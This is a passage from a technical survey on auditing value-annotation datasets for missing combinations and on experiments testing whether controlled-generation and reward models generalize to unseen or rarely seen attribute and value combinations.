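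Finally, a model may have predicted the labels, in which case the data also reflect that model's tendencies. To train a SteerLM model, Wang and colleagues built a predictor of nine scores, five learned from HelpSteer and four from Open Assistant. People had scored humour in one dataset and verbosity in the other, so the predictor had no human-scored examples of how the two go together. Humour and verbosity are one of 20 such pairs, out of 36 possible pairs of scores.

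If the predictor wrongly scores funny answers as short, the training data will show a correlation between humor and brevity that is absent from human ratings. Researchers can check for this by having people score a sample of the same answers on both values, then comparing the correlation in those scores with the correlation in the predictor's. UltraFeedback needs the same check because GPT-4 scored both truthfulness and instruction-following.

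### How to audit a dataset

An audit starts from a table with one row per answer. Each row records a level for every value, the kind of prompt, and who or what gave each score. The developer can then calculate three things:

1. The correlation between every two values, for the whole dataset and for each kind of prompt.
2. The number of answers in each cell, both for every two values and for full combinations.
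3. The share of level pairs that never occur together. Five values with five levels each have 10 pairs of values and 250 pairs of levels, so if 50 of those have no answers, the share is 20%.

A minimum number of answers per cell is also useful, since a cell with three answers is hardly better than an empty one. For datasets that contain only rankings, the share of conflicting pairs can replace the correlation. *Hummer* (2024) proposes the statistic Alignment Dimension Conflict for the same purpose.

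As in the earlier five-by-five grid, the correlations can hide empty cells. Suppose that very short and very long answers are unhelpful and medium-length answers are helpful. The correlation between length and helpfulness can then be zero, although the data contain no very short answers that are helpful. A correlation can also be low because annotators use only a small part of a scale. Coherence correlates less with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, probably because nearly all the answers are coherent. Given the published average and standard deviation, at most 6% of them can have a coherence score of 0 or 1, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that the data cover low coherence scores better.

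Counts for two values at a time would reveal both problems, but they can miss gaps that involve three values. Imagine a dataset with equal numbers of answers in these four combinations of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty:

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low |
| Low | High | High |
| High | Low | High |
| High | High | Low |

Every pair of levels occurs and every correlation is zero, but half of the eight possible combinations are missing, including the one with all three values high.

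Labelling errors matter most in the rarest cells. If annotators wrongly mark 1% of 20,000 bare refusals as very helpful, a cell that should be empty will appear to hold 200 answers. Someone should therefore read a sample from every sparse cell before treating it as covered. Averaging several annotators' scores also helps, especially for qualities on which people disagree. In HelpSteer2, agreement between annotators was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

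Even with perfect labels, an audit can't predict how a model will behave. It covers only the data used for value conditioning, and the model has already learned from a much larger body of text. That text may include combinations missing from the audited data, such as forum replies that are rude but accurate. Good coverage doesn't guarantee success either. The image classifiers in the previous section trained on six of nine combinations and still failed on unseen ones. To find out how a particular model handles a missing combination, a developer has to withhold some combinations from training and test the model on them.

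## Experiments that withhold attribute combinations from training

Researchers have run tests like this since at least 2017, mostly with attributes such as sentiment, topic and tense, which are easier to score than helpfulness or harmlessness. Most of the experiments used versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so their accuracy figures are out of date. The experiments are still useful for designing tests, because the measured loss depends heavily on which combinations the experimenter withholds. Two studies from 2026 used newer models.

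### The CompMCTG benchmark

Zhong and colleagues built a benchmark called CompMCTG from four collections of reviews. The numbers in brackets show how many settings each attribute has.

| Dataset | Attributes | Combinations | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fyelp | Sentiment (2), writer's gender (2), cuisine (5), tense (2) | 40 | 70,000 |
| Amazon | Sentiment (2), product topic (6) | 12 | 120,000 |
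| YELP | Sentiment (2), singular or plural person (2), tense (2) | 8 | 24,000 |
| Mixture | Sentiment (2), topic (4) | 8 | 4,800 |

Within each dataset, every combination has the same number of texts. The attributes are therefore uncorrelated until the experimenter removes something, which Zhong and colleagues did in three ways:

- *Hold-Out* withholds a single combination. They repeated this for every combination in the dataset and averaged the results.
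- *Attribute Compound Divergence* (ACD) withholds half of the combinations, chosen to make the test hard.
- *Few-Shot* trains on as few combinations as possible while keeping every attribute setting in the training data. That leaves 5 of the 40 combinations in Fyelp, 6 of 12 in Amazon, 2 of 8 in YELP and 4 of 8 in Mixture.

They trained each method on the seen combinations, generated texts for seen and unseen ones, and used a separate classifier for each attribute to check the texts. Control accuracy is the average over attributes, so a text with the right sentiment and the wrong tense counts as half right. The *compositional gap* is the share of control accuracy that a method loses on unseen combinations:

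$$G=\frac{A_{\text{seen}}-A_{\text{unseen}}}{A_{\text{seen}}}$$

For example, a method that scores 80% on seen combinations and 72% on unseen ones has a gap of 10%.

### How ACD picks a hard split

ACD looks at pairs of attribute settings, such as "positive" with "past tense". For each pair *i*, let *p<sub>i</sub>* be its frequency among all the pairs in the seen combinations, and *q<sub>i</sub>* its frequency among those in the unseen ones. The divergence between the two halves is

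$$D = 1-\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,q_i^{1-\alpha}$$

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. *D* is 0 if every pair is equally common in both halves, and 1 if no pair occurs in both.

The YELP dataset is small enough to work through by hand. Here are two ways to divide its eight combinations:

| Combination | Even split | Hard split |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, singular, past | Train | Train |
| Positive, singular, present | Withhold | Train |
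| Positive, plural, past | Withhold | Train |
| Positive, plural, present | Train | Withhold |
| Negative, singular, past | Withhold | Train |
| Negative, singular, present | Train | Withhold |
| Negative, plural, past | Train | Withhold |
| Negative, plural, present | Withhold | Withhold |

There are 12 possible pairs of settings. In the even split, each occurs once in each half, so *D* is 0. In the hard split, "positive, singular" occurs twice in training and never in the test, while "negative, plural" occurs only in the test. Only six pairs occur in both halves, each with a frequency of 1/12, so *D* = 1 − 6/12 = 0.5. A half-and-half split of these eight combinations can have a higher divergence only if it removes some setting from training.

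Fyelp's 40 combinations can be split into two equal halves in about 138 billion ways, too many to check. Zhong and colleagues therefore start from a random split, move combinations between the halves whenever this raises *D*, and repeat from new starting points.

If the effects of the attributes add, the four training combinations in the hard split are enough to determine the other four. Under the same assumption, a model would need at least 8 seen combinations in Fyelp, 7 in Amazon, 4 in YELP and 5 in Mixture, but Few-Shot provides fewer in every case. In one Mixture split, "positive" occurs only in car reviews, so the model can't learn from the labels alone which features of those texts make them positive. To succeed, it must use something else, such as what it already knows about the word "positive".

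With only two attributes, each combination is a single pair of attribute values, so no pair can occur in both halves and *D* is always 1. Zhong and colleagues therefore use the same splits for ACD and Few-Shot on Amazon and Mixture, so the averages for the two tests are partly based on the same splits.

### What happened on unseen combinations

The table gives control accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets. CTRL is the control-code method from the first section. Contrastive Prefix and DCG train short sequences of vectors placed before the text and leave GPT-2 unchanged. FUDGE uses a classifier to steer the model during generation. LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 were given five example texts in the prompt and received no training.

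| Method | Hold-Out seen | Hold-Out unseen | ACD seen | ACD unseen | Few-Shot seen | Few-Shot unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 78.9 | 75.1 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 77.9 | 65.9 |
| Contrastive Prefix | 83.8 | 80.4 | 81.2 | 69.8 | 79.9 | 57.6 |
| DCG | 79.7 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 67.7 | 78.9 | 59.3 |
| FUDGE | 59.4 | 42.1 | 57.2 | 41.5 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
| LLaMA-2, prompted | 62.6 | 40.8 | 63.0 | 42.1 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
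| GPT-3.5, prompted | 56.6 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 49.8 | 56.6 | 49.5 |

CTRL's compositional gap is 4.8% on Hold-Out, 10.1% on ACD and 15.3% on Few-Shot. Contrastive Prefix is the most accurate method on unseen combinations when only one is missing from training, but CTRL is clearly ahead when most are missing.

The gap formula understates these losses because it doesn't subtract the score a method would get without using its settings, which is about 41% on average over the four datasets. Measured from that baseline, CTRL loses about a third of its control on Few-Shot and DCG loses about half. A method that doesn't work can also have a small gap. PPLM, another method that steers with a classifier, has the lowest average gap in the benchmark, only 3.7%, because it scores at about chance on both seen and unseen combinations.

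LLaMA-2's fall from 62.6% to 40.8%, which is chance level, on Hold-Out is weak evidence about whether it can recombine attributes. Zhong and colleagues labeled the attributes with codes such as "cuisine-0" instead of words. For a seen combination, all five examples in the prompt had that combination, so the model could imitate them without understanding the codes. For an unseen combination, the examples were a random sample from the training data. On Fyelp, about a third of such samples contain no example of the requested cuisine, so the model cannot find out what the code means. A fairer test would use words such as "Mexican" and choose the examples in the same way for seen and unseen combinations.

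On Fyelp, CTRL was trained on 68,250 texts for Hold-Out, 35,000 for ACD and 8,750 for Few-Shot. Its accuracy on seen combinations hardly changed (69.4%, 69.2% and 69.5%). Its accuracy on unseen combinations fell from 68.3% to 65.3% and then 59.8%. Since training on fewer texts did not reduce accuracy on seen combinations, the drop on unseen ones probably comes from poorer coverage of combinations in the training data.

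The choice of combinations matters as well as their number. Zhong and colleagues also withheld a random half of Fyelp's combinations, and CTRL's gap was then close to zero, compared with 5.65% when ACD chose the half. A random half leaves almost every pair of settings somewhere in the training data, with fewer than two of Fyelp's 42 pairs missing on average. If most interactions involve only two attributes, training on a random half covers nearly all of them. A developer who tests a value-conditioned model on randomly withheld combinations could therefore wrongly conclude that it generalizes well.

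### How the models failed

Some of the failures look like entanglement. In Mixture's Few-Shot splits, each topic appears with only one sentiment in training, and every test request pairs a topic with the other sentiment. DCG produced the requested topic 83.8% of the time but the requested sentiment only 40.3%, which is worse than guessing. The model seems to have partly learned each topic's training sentiment as a feature of the topic.

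A method called Prior did the same thing with just one combination missing. It represents each attribute as a region in a shared space and looks for where the requested regions overlap. On Amazon's Hold-Out test, its topic accuracy fell from 79.5% to 71.0%, but its sentiment accuracy fell from 83.8% to 25.8%. If the training data had no positive book reviews, for example, a request for one would usually have produced a negative review. Zhong and colleagues examined the regions of a closely related method and found that they overlapped only for combinations in the training data. DCG and CTRL had little or no trouble with sentiment in this Amazon test, so a missing combination doesn't always cause this failure.

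Accuracy also falls more for some attributes than for others. On YELP's Few-Shot test, CTRL's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 81.9% for sentiment, from 89.7% to 62.7% for tense and from 76.6% to 47.5% for person. Before this training, GPT-2 had probably learned to distinguish positive from negative reviews much better than singular from plural ones. An average over attributes hides these differences and is a poor measure of how often a text has every requested attribute. On Fyelp's Hold-Out test, CTRL's four accuracies on seen combinations were 88%, 61%, 61% and 68%. If the errors were independent, only about 22% of texts would have had all four attributes right.

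Most of these failures would be hard to notice from the text alone. On Hold-Out, CTRL's texts had a perplexity of 51.2 for both seen and unseen combinations, so a user would get an equally fluent review with the wrong attributes.

### Training the model to tell combinations apart

*Seen to Unseen* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2023) introduces DCG, a method for making a chatbot reply with a chosen emotion and a chosen type of speech act, such as a question. Some earlier methods learn a separate set of vectors for each attribute setting. DCG instead passes the attribute words through one small network shared by all settings, so what it learns from one combination can affect the vectors for another.

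It also adds a disentanglement loss. For each real reply *r* to a conversation *d* with labels *c*, the training procedure makes up false combinations *c′*, each with at least one label changed, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\log\frac{P(r\mid d,c)}{P(r\mid d,c)+\sum_{c'}P(r\mid d,c')}$$

Suppose the model gives a cheerful question a probability of 0.02 under the correct labels and 0.01 under each of two false combinations. The fraction is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the two false probabilities to 0.001, the fraction rises to 0.91 and the loss falls to 0.10. Ordinary likelihood training would not reward this change, because the probability under the correct labels is unchanged. The extra loss encourages the model to use every label, including one that could be predicted from the others.

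Zeng and colleagues trained models on 18 of the 24 combinations of six emotions and four speech acts, and tested them on the other six. From seen to unseen combinations, CTRL's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 67.3% for emotion and from 43.2% to 33.5% for speech act, while DCG's fell by only 0.4 and 0.1 points. Removing the disentanglement loss lowered DCG's accuracy on unseen combinations from 70.7% to 60.4% for emotion, but only from 39.0% to 38.1% for speech act. This comparison covers only unseen combinations, so it doesn't show whether the loss specifically helps with recombination or makes the model more accurate in general.

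Results on the harder splits in CompMCTG were mixed. On Fyelp, DCG's gap was 1.97% with the ACD split, against 5.65% for CTRL. With the Few-Shot split, DCG's gap was 25.9%, against 14.0% for CTRL. One possible reason for the larger Few-Shot gap is that DCG's false combinations include the unseen ones. With only five real combinations in training, most of the others appear only as wrong answers, so the model never learns what to write for them.

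The loss would also need changing for graded values, because it treats every false combination as equally wrong. An answer with helpfulness 4 is nearly right for a user who asked for 3. The loss could instead give more weight to false combinations that are further from the correct one. This would not fix the problem that an unseen combination can only appear as a wrong answer.

### Rehearsing recombination during training

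Zhong and colleagues proposed a training procedure, Meta-MCTG, that makes the model practise on new combinations. It can be added to CTRL, Contrastive Prefix or DCG. Each update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training texts, for example with the labels "positive, sport, past" and "negative, movie, present". Calculate the usual loss and make a trial gradient step, saving the result in a temporary copy of the model.
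2. Take a second batch from the training data that recombines the same settings, such as "positive, movie, past" and "negative, sport, present".
3. Calculate the temporary copy's loss on this second batch.
4. Add the two losses, with a small weight λ on the second, and use the total to update the original model.

If *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *B*₁ and *B*₂ for the batches and η for the size of the trial step, the total is

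$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;B_1)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;B_1);\,B_2\big)$$

For a small trial step, the second loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;B_2)-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;B_1)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta;B_2)$$

The last part is large when the two gradients point the same way, so the procedure favours parameters for which learning from one set of combinations also helps with the recombined set. It does not favour memorizing "positive, sport, past" as a unit, because that would not help with "positive, movie, past".

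Zhong and colleagues tested the procedure in 18 cases, each a combination of method, dataset and split. Accuracy on unseen attribute combinations rose in 17 of them. The largest gain was 3.64 points, for CTRL on YELP with ACD, where accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.3% and the gap shrank from 12.7% to 9.1%. The median gain was about 0.6 points. They tuned λ separately for different datasets and splits, so some of the smallest gains could come from tuning. In the cases where the gap was large to begin with, most of it remained.

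The procedure can't run on Few-Shot, the test where models lose the most accuracy, because Fyelp's Few-Shot training data contain each cuisine in only one combination. If the first batch has Mexican food only with "negative, male, past", the second batch needs Mexican food with other labels, and the training data have no such text.

Value data usually contain enough combinations for some rehearsal. In the five-by-five grid from the first section, one batch could contain examples with helpfulness 3 and harmlessness 4 and examples with helpfulness 1 and harmlessness 2, and the next could contain examples with helpfulness 3 and harmlessness 2. But the procedure could not rehearse the empty corner, helpfulness 4 with harmlessness 0. It would help there only if what the model learns about recombining moderate levels also applies to extreme ones.

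### Steering with a classifier

An earlier experiment compared a model that reads its settings with one that a classifier steers. In *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, Zhang, Glass and He (2022) turned attributes into requests in ordinary English, such as "Please generate an AG news report with a sports topic." They produced many wordings of the same request with a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of sentence-building rules that each have a probability.

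They trained two kinds of system, both based on the smallest GPT-2:

- The *prefix model* has the command in front of the text and learns to continue with a text that fits, much like SteerLM.
- *FUDGE* leaves the choice of words to an ordinary language model without a command. At each token, a classifier estimates whether the text so far fits the command, and the system multiplies the language model's probabilities by that estimate.

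For each of four news topics, one experiment removed length from every training command about that topic but kept it in commands about the others. The model was then tested on commands that specified both the topic and a length. The table shows the percentage of texts that matched both the requested topic and length, next to the result for a separate model trained on the full set of commands.

| System | All commands in training | Topic-length pair unseen |
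|---|---|---|
| Prefix model | 61.2 | 59.3 |
| FUDGE | 91.4 | 54.8 |

When attribute combinations were withheld from training, the prefix model's score barely fell, while FUDGE lost its entire lead over the prefix model. FUDGE's texts also became much less fluent, with perplexity rising from 12.2 to 57.3. In a similar test on restaurant reviews with five levels of sentiment and five of length, the prefix model's score fell from 54.7% to 53.7%, and FUDGE's fell from 64.0% to below 10%.

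The test was easier than one that withheld the texts themselves. If the chosen topic was sport, both systems still trained on sports articles of every length, and only the commands omitted the length. The prefix model's control over length also had less room to decline, because it was poor from the start.

Other ways of steering with classifiers might still work where FUDGE failed. Zhang and colleagues used a single classifier that took the whole command as input, so it had never been trained on a command that combined this topic with a length. In CompMCTG, FUDGE's classifier had one output for each full combination, and the output for a withheld combination never had a positive example. Neither experiment used a separate classifier for each attribute and multiplied the results. Bayes' rule, as set out earlier, suggests that this version is the most likely to handle unseen combinations. Yang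 and Klein's original FUDGE works this way, and Zhang and colleagues ran it, but only with the full training data.

### Newer models

In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) used Fyelp's splits and classifiers with a different method. An encoder turns each training review into a numerical code with a separate part for each attribute, and this code steers the language model. When a user asks for a combination, a small network predicts the code from the labels. The table shows control accuracy on unseen combinations, where chance is 42.5%.

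| Language model | Parameters | Hold-Out unseen (%) | ACD unseen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 1 billion | 76.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 billion | 64.2 | 60.5 |

On GPT-2 Medium, the model that Zhong and colleagues used, this method does worse than CTRL with Meta-MCTG, which scores 68.7% and 65.8%. The higher scores with LLaMA-3.2 therefore probably come from the newer language model. Size alone doesn't explain them, because the larger Qwen-2.5 does much worse.

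On Hold-Out, LLaMA-3.2's accuracy is 81.7% on seen combinations and 76.1% on the unseen one, a relative drop of about 7%. The smallest GPT-2 falls from 67.7% to 55.2%, a relative drop of about 18%. Better models may therefore recombine attributes better, but this evidence comes from a single withheld combination, whereas Zhong and colleagues averaged over all 40. Bing and Shao point out that a single combination can mislead, because a method that always falls back on the same kind of text will score well if the withheld combination happens to match it.

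The small network also beat a version that only copied the nearest seen combination, by 2.6 to 9.5 points on every unseen split. This baseline would be useful in tests of value settings too, because a model asked for helpfulness 4 and harmlessness 1 could score reasonably well just by answering as it would for 3 and 1.

Bing and Shao's main finding is that an encoder's own attribute classifiers can indicate success even when the generated text often lacks the requested attributes. Instead of predicting the code from the labels, they searched for a code that these classifiers would label with the requested attributes. The search found such codes, but the texts generated from them scored 41.5% on LLaMA-3.2 even for seen combinations, about the same as guessing. These codes were unlike any the language model had trained on. Developers should therefore score the finished text rather than rely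 on signals from inside the system.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, used larger models, with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained one input vector for each of 15 behaviours, such as answering in Spanish, in capital letters or in 50 to 70 words. They then trained one more vector, a learned "and", on pairs of behaviours. This second stage left out four behaviours: answering in German, in title case, in 70 to 90 words and in three sentences. A pair counts as unseen if it includes at least one of these four, so the test is broader than recombining settings that have each appeared in other combinations.

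They counted an answer as correct only if it showed every requested behaviour. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Request | Learned vectors | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Two behaviours, both from the "and" training | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Two behaviours, at least one held out | 76.9 | 71.8 |
| Three behaviours, all from the "and" training | 83.1 | 83.7 |
| Three behaviours, at least one held out | 59.5 | 54.0 |

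The learned vectors score 14 points lower on unseen pairs than on seen ones. Much of this drop must come from the held-out behaviours being harder, rather than from a failure to generalize, because ordinary written instructions score 19 points lower on the same pairs and involved no training on this split. Radevski and colleagues give the example of German in title case, which clashes with German's rule of capitalizing every noun.

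The requests for three behaviours are a cleaner test of recombination. The "and" vector was trained only on pairs, so any three behaviours made a new combination, even if each was familiar. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 83.1%, almost the same drop as for written instructions. Adding a third behaviour makes the task harder, but there is little sign that never having seen three together lowers accuracy further. On the 14-billion-parameter model, adding three-behaviour examples to training even lowered accuracy on unseen triples, from 68.0% to 63.9%.

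Two of the GPT-2 studies also account for some combinations being harder than others. Zhang and colleagues compared their results with those of a separate model trained on all commands. CompMCTG's Hold-Out test withholds every combination in turn, so seen and unseen combinations are equally hard on average. With value settings, the missing combinations are likely to be the hardest, so comparing accuracy on seen and unseen combinations would confuse difficulty with lack of training. A developer can avoid this as Zhang and colleagues did, by training a second model on the withheld combinations too and testing both models on the same requests.

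### What carries over to values

The experiments suggest that models can often fill in a single missing combination but do worse as the gaps in the training data grow. This probably holds for values too, because none of the likely causes is specific to reviews. A model trained on correlated settings can ignore one of them and still do almost as well on its training data, whether the settings are topic and sentiment or helpfulness and harmlessness. How much worse models would do on unseen combinations of values is much less certain, for three reasons.

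Values are graded, whereas most of these attributes are categorical. This could make unseen combinations of values easier to handle, since a model can generalize from neighbouring levels. Zhang and colleagues' test, with five levels of sentiment and five of length, most resembles a grid of values, and their prefix model lost only one point. But their measure, like control accuracy in CompMCTG, treats a miss by one level the same as a miss by four. A test for values should also report the distance from the requested level.

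Values also conflict with each other, unlike most of the attributes in these experiments. A negative review of a Mexican restaurant, for example, is as easy to write in the past tense as in the present. German in title case is a small exception, though that conflict is about spelling. Zhong and colleagues had plenty of real texts for every combination and chose which combinations to withhold. In value data, a combination is often missing because the values conflict, so the low losses in the easier tests are weak evidence of how well a model would generalize to answers that are both very helpful and harmful.

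Finally, values are harder to score. Zhong and colleagues' classifiers identified the sentiment of 98.7% of real Fyelp reviews, but the cuisine of 78.0% and the writer's gender of 70.7%. When a classifier makes that many errors, even perfect control would score poorly. For speech acts, Zeng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 between classifier accuracy and human judgements. Helpfulness is unlikely to be easier to score than speech acts.

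Zhong and colleagues trained their classifiers on every combination, including the ones they withheld from the language model, so the classifiers could recognise an unseen combination when it appeared. But a developer's reward model often learns from data with the same gaps as the language model's. It may then give the wrong harmlessness score to an answer that is both very helpful and harmful, and the test would count a success as a failure, or the reverse. Before trusting such a test, the developer needs people to write or find some answers with the missing combination and check whether the reward model scores them correctly.

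## Experiments that vary how strongly two values are correlated

The experiments in the previous section removed combinations from training entirely. In real value data, many combinations are rare rather than absent, because two values are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of such correlations by training reward models on datasets that differed only in how strongly two variables were correlated. Reward models score answers rather than write them, so the results apply only indirectly to value-conditioned models, though these are often trained on such scores.

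### Truthfulness and instruction-following

The first experiment used pairs of answers to the same prompt from UltraFeedback, where every answer has a score from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for instruction-following. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined the quality of an answer as

$$r = \tfrac14\,(\text{truthfulness}) + \tfrac34\,(\text{instruction-following})$$

and marked the answer with the higher *r* as the winner, choosing at random in a tie. The reward model saw the texts and the winner but neither score, so it had to work out for itself what the winners had in common.

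The experiments used four training sets of 15,000 answer pairs each. The sets differed in how strongly the difference between the two answers' truthfulness scores correlated with the difference between their instruction-following scores. At a correlation of 0.9, the answer that follows instructions better is usually also more truthful.

They then tested each reward model on two sets of new pairs, one with the same correlation as the training data and one with only conflicting pairs, in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. The correlation in the conflicting set is −0.8. The last column of the table gives the expected share of conflicting pairs in training, calculated with their formula ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes normally distributed differences.

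| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation (%) | Accuracy, conflicting pairs (%) | Conflicting pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 68.3 | 62.0 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 67.8 | 59.7 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 14% |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, accuracy falls by 1.7 points on similar data and by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. On conflicting pairs, the model loses nearly half of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing.

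Conflicting pairs matter so much because only they show how to weigh the two values. When one answer is better on both values, any positive weights lead to the right choice. But suppose the correct weights are 0.75 for following instructions and 0.25 for truthfulness, and one answer is one level better at following instructions and two levels less truthful. That answer is the right choice, because it gains 0.75 and loses only 0.5, but a model that weighs the values equally would choose the other one. By the formula, a training set of 15,000 pairs has about 7,500 conflicting pairs at a correlation of 0 and about 2,150 at 0.9.

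Correlation doesn't explain the whole difference between the two tests. Even the model trained on uncorrelated differences did 4.8 points worse on conflicting pairs, probably because the two values partly cancel there and leave a smaller difference in quality to detect.

The row for 0.6 is the most realistic because UltraFeedback's natural correlation is 0.63. A developer who tested a reward model only on held-out pairs from the same source would measure about 67.8% and would not see the 59.7%.

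More data would help, as with any rare combination, and a stronger reward model might help too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar left the language model, Llama-3-8B, unchanged and trained only a small network on its embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text.

### Why HH-RLHF ties each value to one kind of prompt

Their second experiment includes the extreme case, in which some pairings are absent. It uses HH-RLHF, which Anthropic researchers collected in two separate halves, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For the helpfulness half, crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmlessness half, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful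 one. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, workers on the harmlessness half were told to consider only harm. Nobody recorded which answer was more helpful in the harmlessness half, or which was more harmless in the helpfulness half.

A reward model trained on both halves can therefore use the kind of prompt to identify which value the annotators were judging, and then apply that value. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, found that their reward models did this. Adding an input that names the value wouldn't prevent it, because the model could ignore that input.

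Annotators had judged answers to provocative prompts for harmlessness and answers to ordinary prompts for helpfulness. To break this link, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare the same answers on the other value. These counterfactual labels estimate what annotators would have chosen if they had judged that value.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mixed the counterfactual labels with the original ones in six proportions. Here ρ is the probability that an example's objective matches its kind of prompt. In the original data they always match, so ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5 the prompt gives no information about the objective. If the two objectives are equally common and so are the two kinds of prompt, the ordinary correlation coefficient is 2ρ − 1, so ρ = 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of 0.8.

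### Telling a reward model which value to judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared three designs, all of which start from the same fixed Llama-3-8B embeddings:

- *Base* feeds the embedding and the objective label into a single network, which outputs a score.
- *Multihead* first passes the embedding alone through a shared network, which turns it into a representation of 512 numbers. Two small networks called heads then calculate scores from this representation, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The objective label only selects the head.
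- *Adversarial* adds a classifier to the multihead design. The classifier tries to guess the objective from the shared representation, and training pushes the shared network to make it fail.

Each training set had 30,000 examples, half for each objective. The next table gives accuracy in percent on new examples. In a swapped pairing, the objective doesn't match the kind of prompt.

| ρ | Swapped pairings in training | Base, swapped | Multihead, swapped | Adversarial, swapped | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
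|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15,000 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 12,000 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 9,000 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 6,000 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 3,000 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

All three designs score below 55% on swapped pairings when the training data contains none. Adding the first 3,000 swapped pairings raises the adversarial model's score by 5.4 points, from 53.5% to 58.9%. Changing the design at a fixed ρ makes a smaller difference, at most 4.6 points (between Base and Adversarial at ρ = 0.8).

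Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say the separate heads make the model more robust to the correlation. The table only partly supports this. Multihead beats Base by 2.9 points on swapped pairings at ρ = 0.5, where the values are uncorrelated, and its lead shrinks to 0.4 points at ρ = 0.9. Much of the benefit may come from less memorization in general. At ρ = 1, Base got 79.6% of its own training examples right but only 64.1% of new matched ones, while Multihead got 74.1% and 67.9%.

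The adversary does help specifically with correlation between the two values. With 3,000 swapped pairings in training, the adversarial model does about as well on such pairings as Multihead does with 6,000. Its accuracy on matched pairings is also slightly higher than Multihead's at every ρ.

### How the adversary works

Let *ẑ* be the shared representation of a prompt and answer, *c* the objective label (0 or 1), and *q<sub>φ</sub>*(*ẑ*) the classifier's estimate of the probability that *c* is 1. The classifier's loss is the usual one for a yes-or-no prediction, added up over both answers in every pair:

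$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=-\sum\big[\,c\log q_\phi(\hat z)+(1-c)\log(1-q_\phi(\hat z))\,\big]$$

The classifier adjusts its parameters, φ, to make this loss small. The shared network and the two heads adjust theirs to make a different total small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

The first term measures how badly the heads predict which answer won, and λ, set to 1 in this experiment, is the weight on the adversary. Because of the minus sign, the shared network does best when the classifier fails but the heads still predict the winners.

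The adversary is meant to remove information about the kind of prompt, but the training data don't label prompts by kind, so the classifier predicts the objective instead. If *ẑ* reveals the kind of prompt, the classifier can predict the objective correctly with probability ρ. Its average loss is then 0.69 at ρ = 0.5, which is no better than chance, 0.50 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.33 at ρ = 0.9. The shared network can raise the loss back to 0.69 by discarding whatever reveals the kind of prompt. Training gives it no incentive to do this at ρ = 0.5, but the incentive grows as ρ rises. The results are consistent with this. On swapped pairings, the adversary adds 0.8 and 0.6 points at the two lowest values of ρ, but 2.7 and 2.6 points at 0.8 and 0.9.

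At ρ = 1 the adversarial pressure is strongest, yet the adversarial model is the worst of the three on swapped pairings. At this correlation, the helpfulness head has never trained on a provocative prompt. One possible head might rank detailed instructions for the bank robbery above a refusal, and another might do the reverse, yet both could fit the training data equally well. The adversary's loss can't distinguish between them, because it depends on the objective and the representation, not on which answer should win in a swapped pairing. With even a few swapped examples, the ordinary loss can determine which answer should win, and the adversary makes it easier for the heads to apply what they learned on one kind of prompt to the other. The need for some examples of every pairing is the positivity condition from the section on theory.

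Removing information about the kind of prompt could also make a scorer worse at judging whether an answer is harmful, since that depends partly on whether the request is dangerous. The adversary cannot separate this legitimate use of the information from the shortcut. The matched accuracies show no such decline here, but a larger λ might cause one.

### Different annotators for different pairings

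The low scores at ρ = 1 may exaggerate the failure, because crowdworkers labelled the matched pairings and GPT-3.5 labelled the swapped ones. When Siththaranjan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same objective as the crowdworkers, its labels matched theirs on only 63% of pairs.

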